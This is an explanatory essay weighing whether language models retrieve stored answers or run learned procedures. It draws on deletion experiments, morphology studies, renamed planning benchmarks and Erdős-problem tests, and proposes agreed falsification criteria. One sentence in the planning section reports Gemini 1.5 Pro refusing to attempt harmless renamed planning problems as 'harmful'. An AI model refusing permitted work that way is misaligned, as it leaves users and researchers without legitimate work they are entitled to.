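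The pattern is clearer when the model writes out its steps. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to add column by column on a "scratchpad" before giving the answer. The holes in its accuracy became triangles, with the long side of each along the line where a carry begins. For example, the model failed on 47 + 48, where the ones column carries, but succeeded on 42 + 43.

To add 47 + 48, the model has to write 5 and carry 1, then work out 4 + 4 + 1 = 9. Every sum of two numbers in the forties was in the missing square, so no training sum had 4 + 4 in the tens column, with or without a carry. But 42 + 43 needs only 4 + 4 = 8 in that column, and the model was apparently able to reuse this from the units column, where it had appeared many times in training. If the model were comparing whole sums, we would not expect it to get 42 + 43 right and 47 + 48 wrong.

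This model resembles the column adder with 200 entries, but with some left blank. It reuses the facts it has, but it doesn't work out 4 + 4 + 1 by adding 1 to 8. Hu and colleagues call this mechanical recitation, and by their own criterion it depends on which unit rules training covered. Blank entries don't explain everything, though. Removing a square of side 10 leaves 41 + 49 in the training set, which needs the same step, yet models that wrote out their steps did worse on that square than models that answered directly.

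### Removing the square changes the network

The result for modular addition is harder to explain, because small networks can learn to do these sums by adding angles. Hu and colleagues used the same settings as Zhong and colleagues, who had found such a method in networks trained on addition modulo 59. A network trained on a random 80% of the sums got everything right. When they trained five networks on all the sums except a 16-by-16 square, about 8% of the total, all five had holes.

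A network that adds angles accurately should compute 29 + 29 as reliably as any other sum, and it can learn where 29 belongs on each circle from sums outside the square. So these five networks had probably not learned that method properly. Hu and colleagues did not examine the networks' weights, so we don't know what the networks had learned instead.

They conclude that even learning a systematic algorithm depends on seeing similar cases. That may be right, but it concerns how a network learns. A network trained without the square differs from one trained on a random sample. Removing the square may prevent training from finding a general method, but this wouldn't show that a network that has found one compares each new sum with similar ones. Every experiment that involves retraining has this limitation.

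Larger models pretrained on general text did better. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on base-nine addition, they saw no obvious hole. But the model's accuracy fell from 92% on four-digit numbers to 51% on six-digit ones, so it hadn't learned a rule that works at any length. A hole did appear when they replaced the digits with letters, writing "B+I=BA" for 1 + 8 = 10, so whatever helped the model with ordinary digits did not carry over to unfamiliar symbols.

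GPT-3.5 got 97.5% of base-nine sums right in a 300-by-300 square left out of the training examples, compared with almost 100% when the missing sums were chosen at random. Hu and colleagues count the remaining errors as a small hole and suggest that stronger models can use more distant cases. But sums in the middle of that square are about 150 steps from the nearest training example. If examples that far away still count as similar, it is hard to say what result would count against the explanation.

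### A gap where every neighbour is wrong

In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026), Andy Gray of the company Kortical avoided this problem by choosing a task in which nearby examples are always misleading. Gray trained small transformers to predict how a row of zeros and ones changes. Each new cell is 1 if an odd number of three particular cells in the previous row are 1. During training, Gray never gave the model the right output for one of the eight possible three-cell patterns.

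Suppose the missing pattern is 101, whose output is 0. Changing any one of its cells changes the output, so the three closest patterns all have the output 1. The three patterns that differ in two cells have the output 0, and the one that differs in all three has the output 1. If a method lets each known pattern vote, with weights $w_1 \ge w_2 \ge w_3 \ge 0$ for patterns that differ in one, two or three cells, the net support for the right answer is

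$$3w_2 - 3w_1 - w_3,$$

which is never positive. Such a method can at best tie.

A two-layer transformer nevertheless learned the missing output in 47 of 60 longer training runs, but in only 8 of 80 shorter ones. It could learn this output because it had to predict four rows in succession, using its own predictions for each row to work out the next. A wrong output for 101 caused errors in later rows, and training corrected those errors.

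Gray's title is slightly overstated, since the later rows gave the model indirect evidence for the missing part of the rule, enough to determine the output. But that evidence didn't include the answer to any similar pattern, so the model can't have filled the gap by voting among neighbours. Some runs also learned a different rule that fit the training data, which confirms that a wrong answer in a gap can come from a rule.

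The proof covers measures of similarity that decline with distance, but not the similarity a network learns for itself, as in Domingos's formula. Gray also stresses that the experiment shows what transformers can do, not what any large language model does.

Whether a network learns a rule or learns which tokens go where can depend on how varied its training data are. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on a pattern in which certain tokens always filled certain roles, then tested them with those roles swapped. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed the test, as they would if they had learned which tokens go where. Models trained with a larger vocabulary passed. The association between tokens and roles was equally strong in both cases, so the greater variety led the models to learn the rule.

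### Reciting the rule

Hu and colleagues also found evidence in favour of rules. They put a short program for column addition in the prompt and trained models to copy out each line, apply it and write down the new values. After training on only 100 such examples, with numbers of one to five digits, GPT-3.5 got more than 95% of twelve-digit sums right. Llama-2-7B, trained on many more examples, got 91.1% of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40% when it was trained to write out the steps without the rule.

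A twelve-digit sum has no close neighbour among sums of up to five digits, so comparing whole sums can't explain how the models handled one. The errors also look like mistakes in following instructions. The models always chose the right line of the program but sometimes carried it out incorrectly, for example by removing two digits from the end of a list instead of one.

Leaving the program out of the prompt made little difference as long as the model still recited each line in its answer. When it no longer recited the lines, its accuracy dropped sharply. The benefit seems to come from having the instruction in the text just before the model uses it.

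A defender of retrieval could again reply that lookup in small pieces is still lookup. A stronger reply is that people wrote the rule and trained the model to recite it. The experiment shows that a language model can carry out a procedure on inputs far from its training examples, but not that it would discover the procedure from sums alone.

### Learning a phrase the training text never contained

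Researchers can remove a whole grammatical pattern from a language model's training text and see whether the model still learns it. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) did this with phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They found 2,448 examples in a collection of about 100 million words, removed the sentences that contained them and trained small transformers on the rest.

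The test used 2,027 new sentences. To pass an item, a model had to score the correct phrase higher than each of four faulty versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Random guessing would pass 6.25% of the time. Models trained on the full text passed 70% of items, and models trained without any examples of the pattern passed 47%. Simple 2-gram and 4-gram models passed none.

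The search may have missed some examples, so Misra and Mahowald tested whether a few hundred could teach a model a pattern. They replaced 300 of the 2,448 phrases with versions in a made-up order, such as "ninety whopping a pages". The scores barely changed, so a few hundred overlooked examples would not explain the 47%.

Misra and Mahowald then looked for what the models had learned from instead. More common phrases such as "a few days" and "five miles is a long way" also treat a plural measurement as a single thing. When the researchers removed those as well, the models gave unseen phrases like "a beautiful five days" a probability 36.5% lower on average. Removing a large random set of sentences had a smaller effect. Models that did see the pattern in training extended it more readily when its adjectives and nouns had been more varied.

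So the models learned about a phrase from sentences that share some of its structure but few of its words. This rules out a lookup table of phrases, but it doesn't show whether the models had learned a general rule about measurements or were extending "a few days" by analogy.

A larger study casts some doubt on how often this happens. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, removing one of four grammatical patterns at a time. For three of the patterns, accuracy fell to about chance or below. For example, a model trained on all the data preferred correct sentences such as "I'm not playing anymore" to incorrect ones such as "I'm playing anymore" 86% of the time. A model trained without such correct sentences did so 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The researchers chose patterns that depend on a few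 particular words, such as "himself" and "anymore", so removing them may have left fewer related examples to learn from than there are for "a beautiful five days".

They also removed sentences that support particular facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of. This did much less damage than removing the grammar examples, though we might expect it to do more if models retrieve facts and handle grammar by rule. Accuracy on facts that the training text supported fell from 18.8% to 15.1% in one model and from 20.5% to 17.3% in another. The models may be guessing some answers from other mentions of the places and people involved. Deletion shows whether the remaining text is enough for a model to produce an answer, and a model can need examples to learn a rule as much as to learn a fact.

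Influence functions, which estimate this kind of dependence without retraining, gave similar results. For the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the sentences ranked among the ten most influential for a fact mentioned both of its parts, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one.

### Why regular words can't decide

Telling rules apart from analogy requires cases where the two lead to different choices. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) found such cases in how English turns adjectives into nouns. "Available" becomes "availability" and "selfish" becomes "selfishness", but adjectives in -ive and -ous can take either ending.

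They studied GPT-J because its training text is public. For each of four adjective endings, they invented 50 adjectives that never occur in that text and checked whether GPT-J gave a higher probability to the noun in -ity or the one in -ness. They then fitted two older models of human word formation to the adjectives and nouns in the same text. The rule model forms rules such as "after -tive, add -ity" and applies the matching rule with the best record. The exemplar model stores all the words, adds up the new adjective's similarity to the stored words that take each noun ending, and picks the ending with the higher total. They fitted two versions of each model, one that counts every distinct word once (types) and one that counts every occurrence (tokens).

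The table gives the share of GPT-J's choices that each version predicted.

| Adjective ending | Rules, types | Rules, tokens | Exemplars, types | Exemplars, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | .893 | .893 | .893 | .893 |
| -ish | .997 | .997 | .997 | .997 |
| -ive | .658 | .662 | .622 | .688 |
| -ous | .657 | .613 | .610 | .703 |

The first two rows can't distinguish the models. A rule that adds -ness after -ish turns the invented adjective "friquish" into "friquishness". The exemplar model gives the same answer because the similar words, such as "selfish", all take -ness. Whenever a pattern has almost no exceptions, applying the rule and comparing with similar words give the same result, so a model's rule-like output could come from either.

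With variable endings, the models can predict different suffixes. For "pepulative", the rule model predicts -ity. The exemplar model that counts tokens gives a lot of weight to "manipulative", because "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text and "manipulativity" only 26 times. This model predicts -ness, and so does GPT-J.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that GPT-J works by analogy with stored words, but the table supports this less firmly than they suggest. Only the exemplar model that counts tokens had an advantage, since the one that counts types did worst on both variable endings. On -ive, the token-counting exemplar model's lead over the token-counting rule model, .688 to .662, was not statistically significant. Even the best exemplar model predicted only about 70% of GPT-J's choices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

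They have a second argument, which also covers the regular endings. GPT-J was more confident about nouns it had seen more than 100 times than about nouns it had seen at most ten times, whichever ending they took. If the model made every noun in -ishness by rule, they argue, its confidence shouldn't depend on how often it had seen that noun. This is good evidence that GPT-J stores information about individual words. But the networks that learned both a rule and exceptions show that a network can store common words and also have a rule for new ones. So we can't infer how GPT-J handles "friquish" from the effect of frequency on familiar words.

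Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 English speakers to choose between the nouns. An exemplar model again predicted the choices best, but this time it was the version that counts each word once. If forming a noun by analogy counts as retrieval rather than linguistic ability, the people in this study were probably retrieving as well. GPT-4, which is newer and larger than GPT-J, agreed with the most popular human choice less often than GPT-J did, on only 44% of adjectives in -ive and 40% of those in -ous.

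### Tests on newer models

All these language models are old by 2026 standards. GPT-2 dates from 2019, GPT-J from 2021 and GPT-4 from 2023. The recent deletion experiments still use small models, because researchers have to control the training text and retrain the model each time they remove something from it. Outsiders can't do that with a leading commercial model, so they can only test its behaviour.

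Such tests show that results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) examines the phrase "let alone", as in "he can't run a mile, let alone a marathon". Using it properly means knowing that a marathon is the harder of the two. Small models, trained on about as much text as a person encounters, learned the phrase's grammar but got 4.9% right on a test of its meaning. GPT-4.1, a commercial model from 2025, got 94.0%. Since nobody has removed "let alone" from GPT-4.1's training text, its score doesn't show whether it learned a rule or saw enough similar examples.

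Researchers can still invent words that no training text contains. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) tests how people and language models extend a new verb from one kind of sentence to another. People readily used the relation between active and passive sentences, even when they associated no meaning with the verb. The language models generalised differently. A model has seen an invented verb only in the test, so it must extend the verb using what it learned about other verbs, whether as a rule or as a set of words to compare it with.

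## Does the compilation reply make the retrieval view unfalsifiable?

The compilation reply applies whether a model extends an invented verb by rule or by analogy with other verbs, because the model learned any rule and all the other verbs from the same text. It also applies whether a network gets the sums missing from its training data right or wrong. An experiment can't support a view that fits all its possible outcomes, so we need to know whether any outcome could count against the retrieval view.

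### Theories that rule something out

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. One of his examples was Einstein's general relativity, which implies that the Sun's gravity shifts the apparent positions of stars seen close to it by a definite amount. Astronomers photographed such stars during the eclipse of 1919, and a photograph without the shift would have refuted the theory.

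For contrast, Popper imagined a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A follower of the psychologist Alfred Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Since this explanation would fit whatever the men did, their behaviour doesn't support it.

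Scientists rarely give up a theory at the first bad result, though, and they are often right not to. By the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path astronomers had calculated using Newton's theory. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated where that planet should be, and in 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. He later proposed another unknown planet to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but nobody ever found it.

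Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who built on Popper's work, proposed a test for such revisions. A revision is progressive if the revised theory makes new predictions and at least some of them come true. It is degenerating if it only accommodates the result that prompted it.

### One word with two jobs

On the origin reading, a network that fails every unfamiliar sum is retrieving, and so is a network or a child that gets them all right. No test score could count against the claim. That doesn't make it false, because it works as a definition of "retrieval", and definitions don't need experimental support. But the definition can't be used to predict how a model will do on the next problem.

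The process reading is falsifiable. A network that only returned stored answers couldn't have solved new modular addition problems, and one that combined the answers from similar examples couldn't have filled the gap in Gray's experiment. So these two versions of the view are false of those networks, though they could still be true of others.

The retrieval view interests people mainly because of its practical consequences. If models retrieve, we should expect them to struggle with problems unlike their training text, discount their exam results and check their plans. These expectations depend on the process reading. The compilation reply seems to support them only if the word changes meaning partway through an argument like this one:

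1. The network's procedure came from training examples, so the network is retrieving.
2. A system that retrieves can't go beyond what it has stored.
3. So the network will fail on problems it hasn't stored.

"Retrieving" refers to an origin in the first line and to a process in the second. The argument implies that the network that learned addition modulo 113 would fail on the sums left out of training, but the network gets nearly all of them right.

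The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this kind of move in 2005 after the motte-and-bailey castle, whose occupants lived in a pleasant but exposed courtyard (the bailey) and retreated to a tower on a mound (the motte) when attacked. The origin reading is like the tower because it is easy to defend, but the conclusions people care about all depend on a stronger reading that is harder to defend.

Kambhampati is right that better plans after fine-tuning wouldn't prove that a model can plan. But his remark that fine-tuning only turns planning into retrieval is a claim about what the model has learned, and it needs evidence of its own.

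### What a defender can answer

A defender can reply that a procedure's origin matters because it limits where the procedure works and how reliable it is. Thomas McCoy and colleagues had argued that, because language models learn to predict text, they should do better when the task or the right answer is a common kind of text, even if the rare version is no harder. In 2024 they tested this on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better than earlier models, but it was still more accurate on the common versions and used fewer intermediate tokens on them. Someone who knew only that o1 contains procedures would have had no reason to expect this difference.

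This is a good argument for studying where abilities come from. But the prediction came from a specific claim about how training affects performance, and that claim could have been wrong. We can't predict where a network will fail just from knowing that it learned from examples. A network that had learned column addition from examples, with all 200 entries correct, would be reliable on every sum.

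Defenders can also say that the retrieval view is a research programme rather than a single hypothesis. Lakatos held that a programme has a hard core that its supporters protect and surrounding assumptions that they are free to change. If astronomers had dropped Newton's theory when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, they would have missed Neptune. Supporters of retrieval may likewise keep their central idea and change their account of a particular kind of model. That seems fair, as long as we then ask what the changed account predicts.

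The best reply from defenders of the retrieval view is that their opponents can avoid refutation just as easily. Someone who believes that a model runs a procedure can attribute every mistake to an imperfect procedure. When Leela's network found the right move and then played a different one, researchers said it had a method that didn't control its output. They had evidence for this, but without such evidence the same explanation would fit any failure.

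To make a claim that can fail, the critic has to say what kind of imperfection to expect. Suppose a model plans by a sound method but slips at random, getting each step right with probability $p$. It then gets a plan of $n$ steps right with probability

$$p^n.$$

If a model gets each step right with probability $p = 0.99$, it should get 82% of 20-step plans right and 13% of 200-step plans. If accuracy drops much faster than this as plans get longer, random slips can't explain the drop.

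### Renaming the blocks

Kambhampati's group proposed a test that could have counted against their view. If a model solves planning problems by retrieving similar text, changing the names in a problem should make that text harder to find. Changing the names should not affect a system that works from the rules, just as it does not affect ordinary planning programs.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), a paper by the group, adapts the idea from "Mystery", a planning domain that the AI researcher Drew McDermott created. The group disguised Blocks World in two ways. The deceptive version uses real words with the wrong associations, so picking up a block becomes "attack". The random version uses meaningless strings. Both versions keep the same rules about what each action requires and changes.

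GPT-4 solved about a third of 600 ordinary problems with three to five blocks. *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark the group built and later updated with GPT-4 results, reports that the model solved 26 of the 600 when the names were deceptive and 12 when they were random. The group concluded that GPT-4 had probably been matching patterns, since reasoning should still have worked after the names changed.

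GPT-4 did worse with random strings than with words like "attack", even though random strings don't suggest anything. This is evidence against the idea that the words had simply confused it. Another possibility is that GPT-4 can reason, but only with familiar words. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested this by adding a key to the prompt that translated the disguised names back into the ordinary ones. With the key, GPT-4 solved 10% of the problems. A model that could combine simple operations would translate each problem, solve it and translate the answer back, which should have brought the score close to GPT-4's usual third.

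Other chat models did no better. Llama 3.1 405B, the best on problems with ordinary names, solved 62.6% of those but only 0.8% of the renamed ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to attempt the renamed problems on the grounds that answering would be harmful. By the summer of 2024, then, a risky prediction of the retrieval view had held up across several companies' models.

### What reasoning models did to the test

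OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024, and Valmeekam and colleagues tested it within about a week. It solved 587 of the 600 problems in their ordinary form, 317 with deceptive names and 224 with random strings. They had called earlier models "approximate retrievers", but wrote that o1 seemed to be an "approximate reasoner" and was fundamentally different in nature. They had said what retrieval couldn't do, and when a system did it, they stopped calling that system a retriever, as we would hope from people who hold a falsifiable view.

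*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) also found serious weaknesses in o1-preview. The model solved 94% of delivery problems in a domain called Logistics, but 52% when the names were random. Of 100 Blocks World problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. On 110 larger problems, whose shortest solutions took 20 to 40 steps, it got 23.6% right.

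The result on larger problems counts against the idea that o1-preview ran a sound method with random slips. It solved 97.8% of the smaller problems, which needed 2 to 16 steps. Even if all of those had needed only two steps, the per-step accuracy $p$ would have to be at least 0.989, and the model should have solved at least 64% of the 40-step problems. Its actual score was far below that. However, this early version seemed to have a cap on how many intermediate tokens it could write, and the researchers thought the cap might have lowered its scores.

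Kambhampati and colleagues changed their language again in 2025, after DeepSeek published details of its reasoning model R1. The model solved 582 ordinary problems and 256 renamed ones. The group now described training such models as turning reasoning into retrieval, and left open whether the models had got beyond approximate retrieval.

They had a reason for the change. In 2024 they had guessed that o1 might search through possible chains of steps while it answered. R1 does no such search. It produces one token after another, as earlier language models do, and differs from them only in its training. But its score on the renamed problems was much closer to o1's than to GPT-4's. If the way a model produces tokens is enough to make it a retriever, then no score on renamed problems could have shown otherwise, and the renaming test did not test for retrieval.

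The revised account still predicts that accuracy will fall quickly on problems larger than those used in training, so it isn't empty by Lakatos's standard. Outsiders can't properly check this prediction on commercial models because they don't know how large the training problems were.

Newer models have done much better on renamed problems. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new problems in eight domains and replaced every name with a random string. Some of the Blocks World problems had hundreds of blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The table combines these results with those from the group's 600 small problems, which had deceptive new names and no worked example in the prompt.

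| Model | Problems | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, new names | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 600 small | 210 | 1 | under 1% |
| o1-preview | 600 small | 587 | 317 | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 600 small | 582 | 256 | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 360 harder | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 360 harder | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-5 | 360 harder | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 360 harder | 245 | 231 | 94% |

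The best of the three conventional planning programs in the study solved 234 problems, with or without the original names. It had half an hour per problem on one processor core, while the language models needed far more computing power.

A defender might reply that Gemini recognised the problems despite the new names. Its intermediate text shows that it did identify four of the eight domains from their structure, including Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. If its success depended on recognition, we would expect random names to cause a larger loss in the four domains it never identified. But the loss there was slightly smaller. Gemini solved 141 problems in those domains with ordinary names and 134 with random ones, a loss of 5%. In the domains it identified, it went from 104 to 97, a loss of about 7%.

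This argument relies on the intermediate text to show what Gemini recognised. Quanta Magazine reports that Kambhampati calls such text "mumblings", and if he is right, Gemini could have recognised a domain without the text showing it. A better test would use a domain whose rules resemble nothing in the planning literature. A model that did well there couldn't be matching the words or the structure of a known problem.

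In both of their 2024 papers, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that approximate retrieval alone can't solve planning "generally and robustly". By that reasoning, a model that plans generally and robustly must be doing more than retrieving. Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't quite meet that standard, since it failed on about a third of the problems and its plans aren't guaranteed to be correct. But the renaming test no longer supports the retrieval view for the best models as it did for GPT-4, so someone who thinks that Gemini only retrieves needs a different test that it fails.

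### Problems without a published answer

Renamed planning problems still have well-known solutions, but a model can't solve an open problem in mathematics by finding the answer in its training text. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, tested models on open problems posed or popularised by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered especially hard and interesting. To solve one, a model had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

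Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra, then an unreleased OpenAI model, solved two, and the other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, Astra solved three more, but 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems produced no solutions. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) calls such breakthroughs "real but still fairly uncommon".

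One of the five is a conjecture that Erdős and Vera Sós made in 1962. Suppose some pairs among $n$ people are friends, and choose any pattern of friendships among $k$ people that is connected and has no loops. The conjecture says that the pattern must appear somewhere if there are more than $(k-2)n/2$ friendships. For $k = 3$, the pattern is one person with two friends. Ten people with six friendships must contain it, because six friendships have twelve ends shared among ten people, so someone has at least two friends.

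Astra's proof imagines lining the people up in every possible order and, in each line, marking everyone who is a friend of the person at the front. With $m$ friendships, there are $2m(n-1)!$ marks in total, since each friendship produces one mark whenever either friend is at the front. Astra showed that if the pattern appears nowhere, there can be at most $(k-2)\,n!$ marks. So

$$2m\,(n-1)! \le (k-2)\,n!, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad m \le \frac{(k-2)\,n}{2}.$$

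Any more friendships than that, and the pattern has to appear. Bloom found the proof surprisingly short and elegant.

On the origin reading, Astra retrieved this proof, and it would still count as retrieving if it had solved all 68 problems or none. On the process reading, the result rules out the simplest version of the view, in which a model returns a finished solution from its training text. "Open" means only that Bloom knew of no solution, so an obscure problem might already have a published answer. But many mathematicians had worked on most of these problems and would probably have noticed one. Astra also solved one problem four times, apparently with three distinct proofs, which is hard to explain if it was returning a single stored proof.

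A more careful defender would say that Astra recombined known techniques. Counting the same thing in two ways, as in the proof about friendships, is a standard method in this area of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who describes a range from reproducing a published solution to recombining known results in ways that can be legitimate research. They add that a small change to existing methods may solve even a famous problem, and that experts can need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one. So the run doesn't show that Astra had an idea with no precedent. But if any recombination counts as retrieval, much of what mathematicians publish is retrieval too, so the defender needs to say which combinations a retriever can't produce.

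Kambhampati could also answer that Astra worked much as he recommends, with an external program checking the model's guesses. Astra could use Lean, search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, and keep revising its proof until the money or time ran out. The checker explains why we can trust the five solutions, but it doesn't explain how Astra came up with them, since Astra still had to propose a correct proof for the checker to accept.

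We should treat other recent claims about AI and mathematics separately, because the evidence for them is weaker or of a different kind. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, GPT-5 had instead found published papers that Bloom didn't know about, which is retrieval in the ordinary sense. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ten new results in mathematics and computer science. Bloom called them "big news", but SiliconANGLE noted that none had been peer reviewed, and that a mathematician still had to confirm that the formal statements matched the original problems.

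OpenAI then released more than 700 proofs in October, including solutions to many of the 68 problems. Counting all sources, 17 of the 68 had solutions by October 29, according to Epoch AI's results page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The page separately lists solutions that didn't come from Epoch's own runs. The published proofs will also change what the benchmark measures. No model Epoch had evaluated by then had training data from after June 2026, but later models may learn these proofs. If one of them proves the conjecture about friendships, it may just be reproducing a published proof.

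### Abstractions made of exemplars

Psychologists had a very similar argument about children in 2020. Ben Ambridge, who studies how children learn to speak, argued in *Against Stored Abstractions* that knowing a language requires only stored exemplars. On this account, people who hear a new verb such as "blick" form its past tense, "blicked", by comparing it on the spot with verbs they remember, such as "lick" and "kick", rather than by applying a rule. Part of his case was that nobody can state the abstractions that people supposedly store. A definition of "table", for instance, would have to include pool tables and data tables but exclude chairs.

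The journal *First Language* published the article with replies from other researchers. Some objected that Ambridge hadn't described a working model that could do all this without abstractions. Zettersten, Schonberg and Lupyan asked in the title of their reply, *What Does a Radical Exemplar View Not Predict?*

The compilation reply faces the same dilemma that Kyle Mahowald, George Kachergis and Michael Frank raised for Ambridge's theory. They asked whether neural networks count as exemplar models, since networks can store much of their training data but also compress it and form abstractions. If networks do count, the three wrote, the theory rules out little that researchers could find. If they don't, it is odd that true exemplar models aren't competitive in language technology.

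Ambridge changed his position in a response whose title includes "You're all right, and I've changed my mind". He proposed "abstractions made of exemplars", meaning that people store what they hear, apart from what they forget or fail to notice, and also represent it at several levels of abstraction. His models for this were neural networks such as BERT and GPT-3. He still thought grammatical categories such as "determiner" were only rough, human-readable descriptions of the abstractions that brains and networks form.

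The reply was generous, and it dropped a claim that his critics had made hard to defend. But the new position is harder to test. Under the original theory, people form a new past tense using only stored examples, which an experiment could contradict. If they may use examples, abstractions or both, almost any result will fit. "Made of exemplars" could mean that the abstractions came from examples, which everyone in the debate could accept, or that people still consult the examples when they speak, which is a claim about process.

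Neural networks are also an awkward model for a theory in which people keep nearly everything they hear. A trained network can recite only a small part of its training text, so it better illustrates abstractions that remain after most of the examples they came from are lost.

### Results to agree on beforehand

Ambridge and his critics moved closer together but did not agree on a test of what speakers do with a new word. Researchers who disagree about language models could do better by writing down, before an experiment, which results each side would accept as evidence against its view. They would need to name a model and a task and set exact thresholds. A single result wouldn't end either research programme, but the losing side would then have to revise its view in a way that predicts something new.

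| Experiment | Would count against retrieval | Would count against a reusable procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Invent a planning domain after the model's training ends, and test it with ordinary names and random ones | the model solves most problems under both sets of names | the model fails with random names even when the prompt translates them |
| Test on problems larger than any in training, with the training sizes published | accuracy falls no faster than random slips would predict | accuracy collapses just beyond the largest training size, with room left to write more steps |
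| Retrain without a group of similar cases, choosing cases whose neighbours all have different answers | the model gets the missing cases right | the model gives the neighbours' answers |
| Change an intermediate result inside the network | the final answer changes as the procedure predicts | the final answer stays the same |
| Compare common and rare versions of a task that need the same steps | accuracy is the same on both | accuracy depends on how common the wording is, whatever the number of steps |
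| Give the model open problems and have specialists trace its solutions | a solution depends on a step with no close precedent in earlier work | every solution turns out to be an existing proof with small changes |
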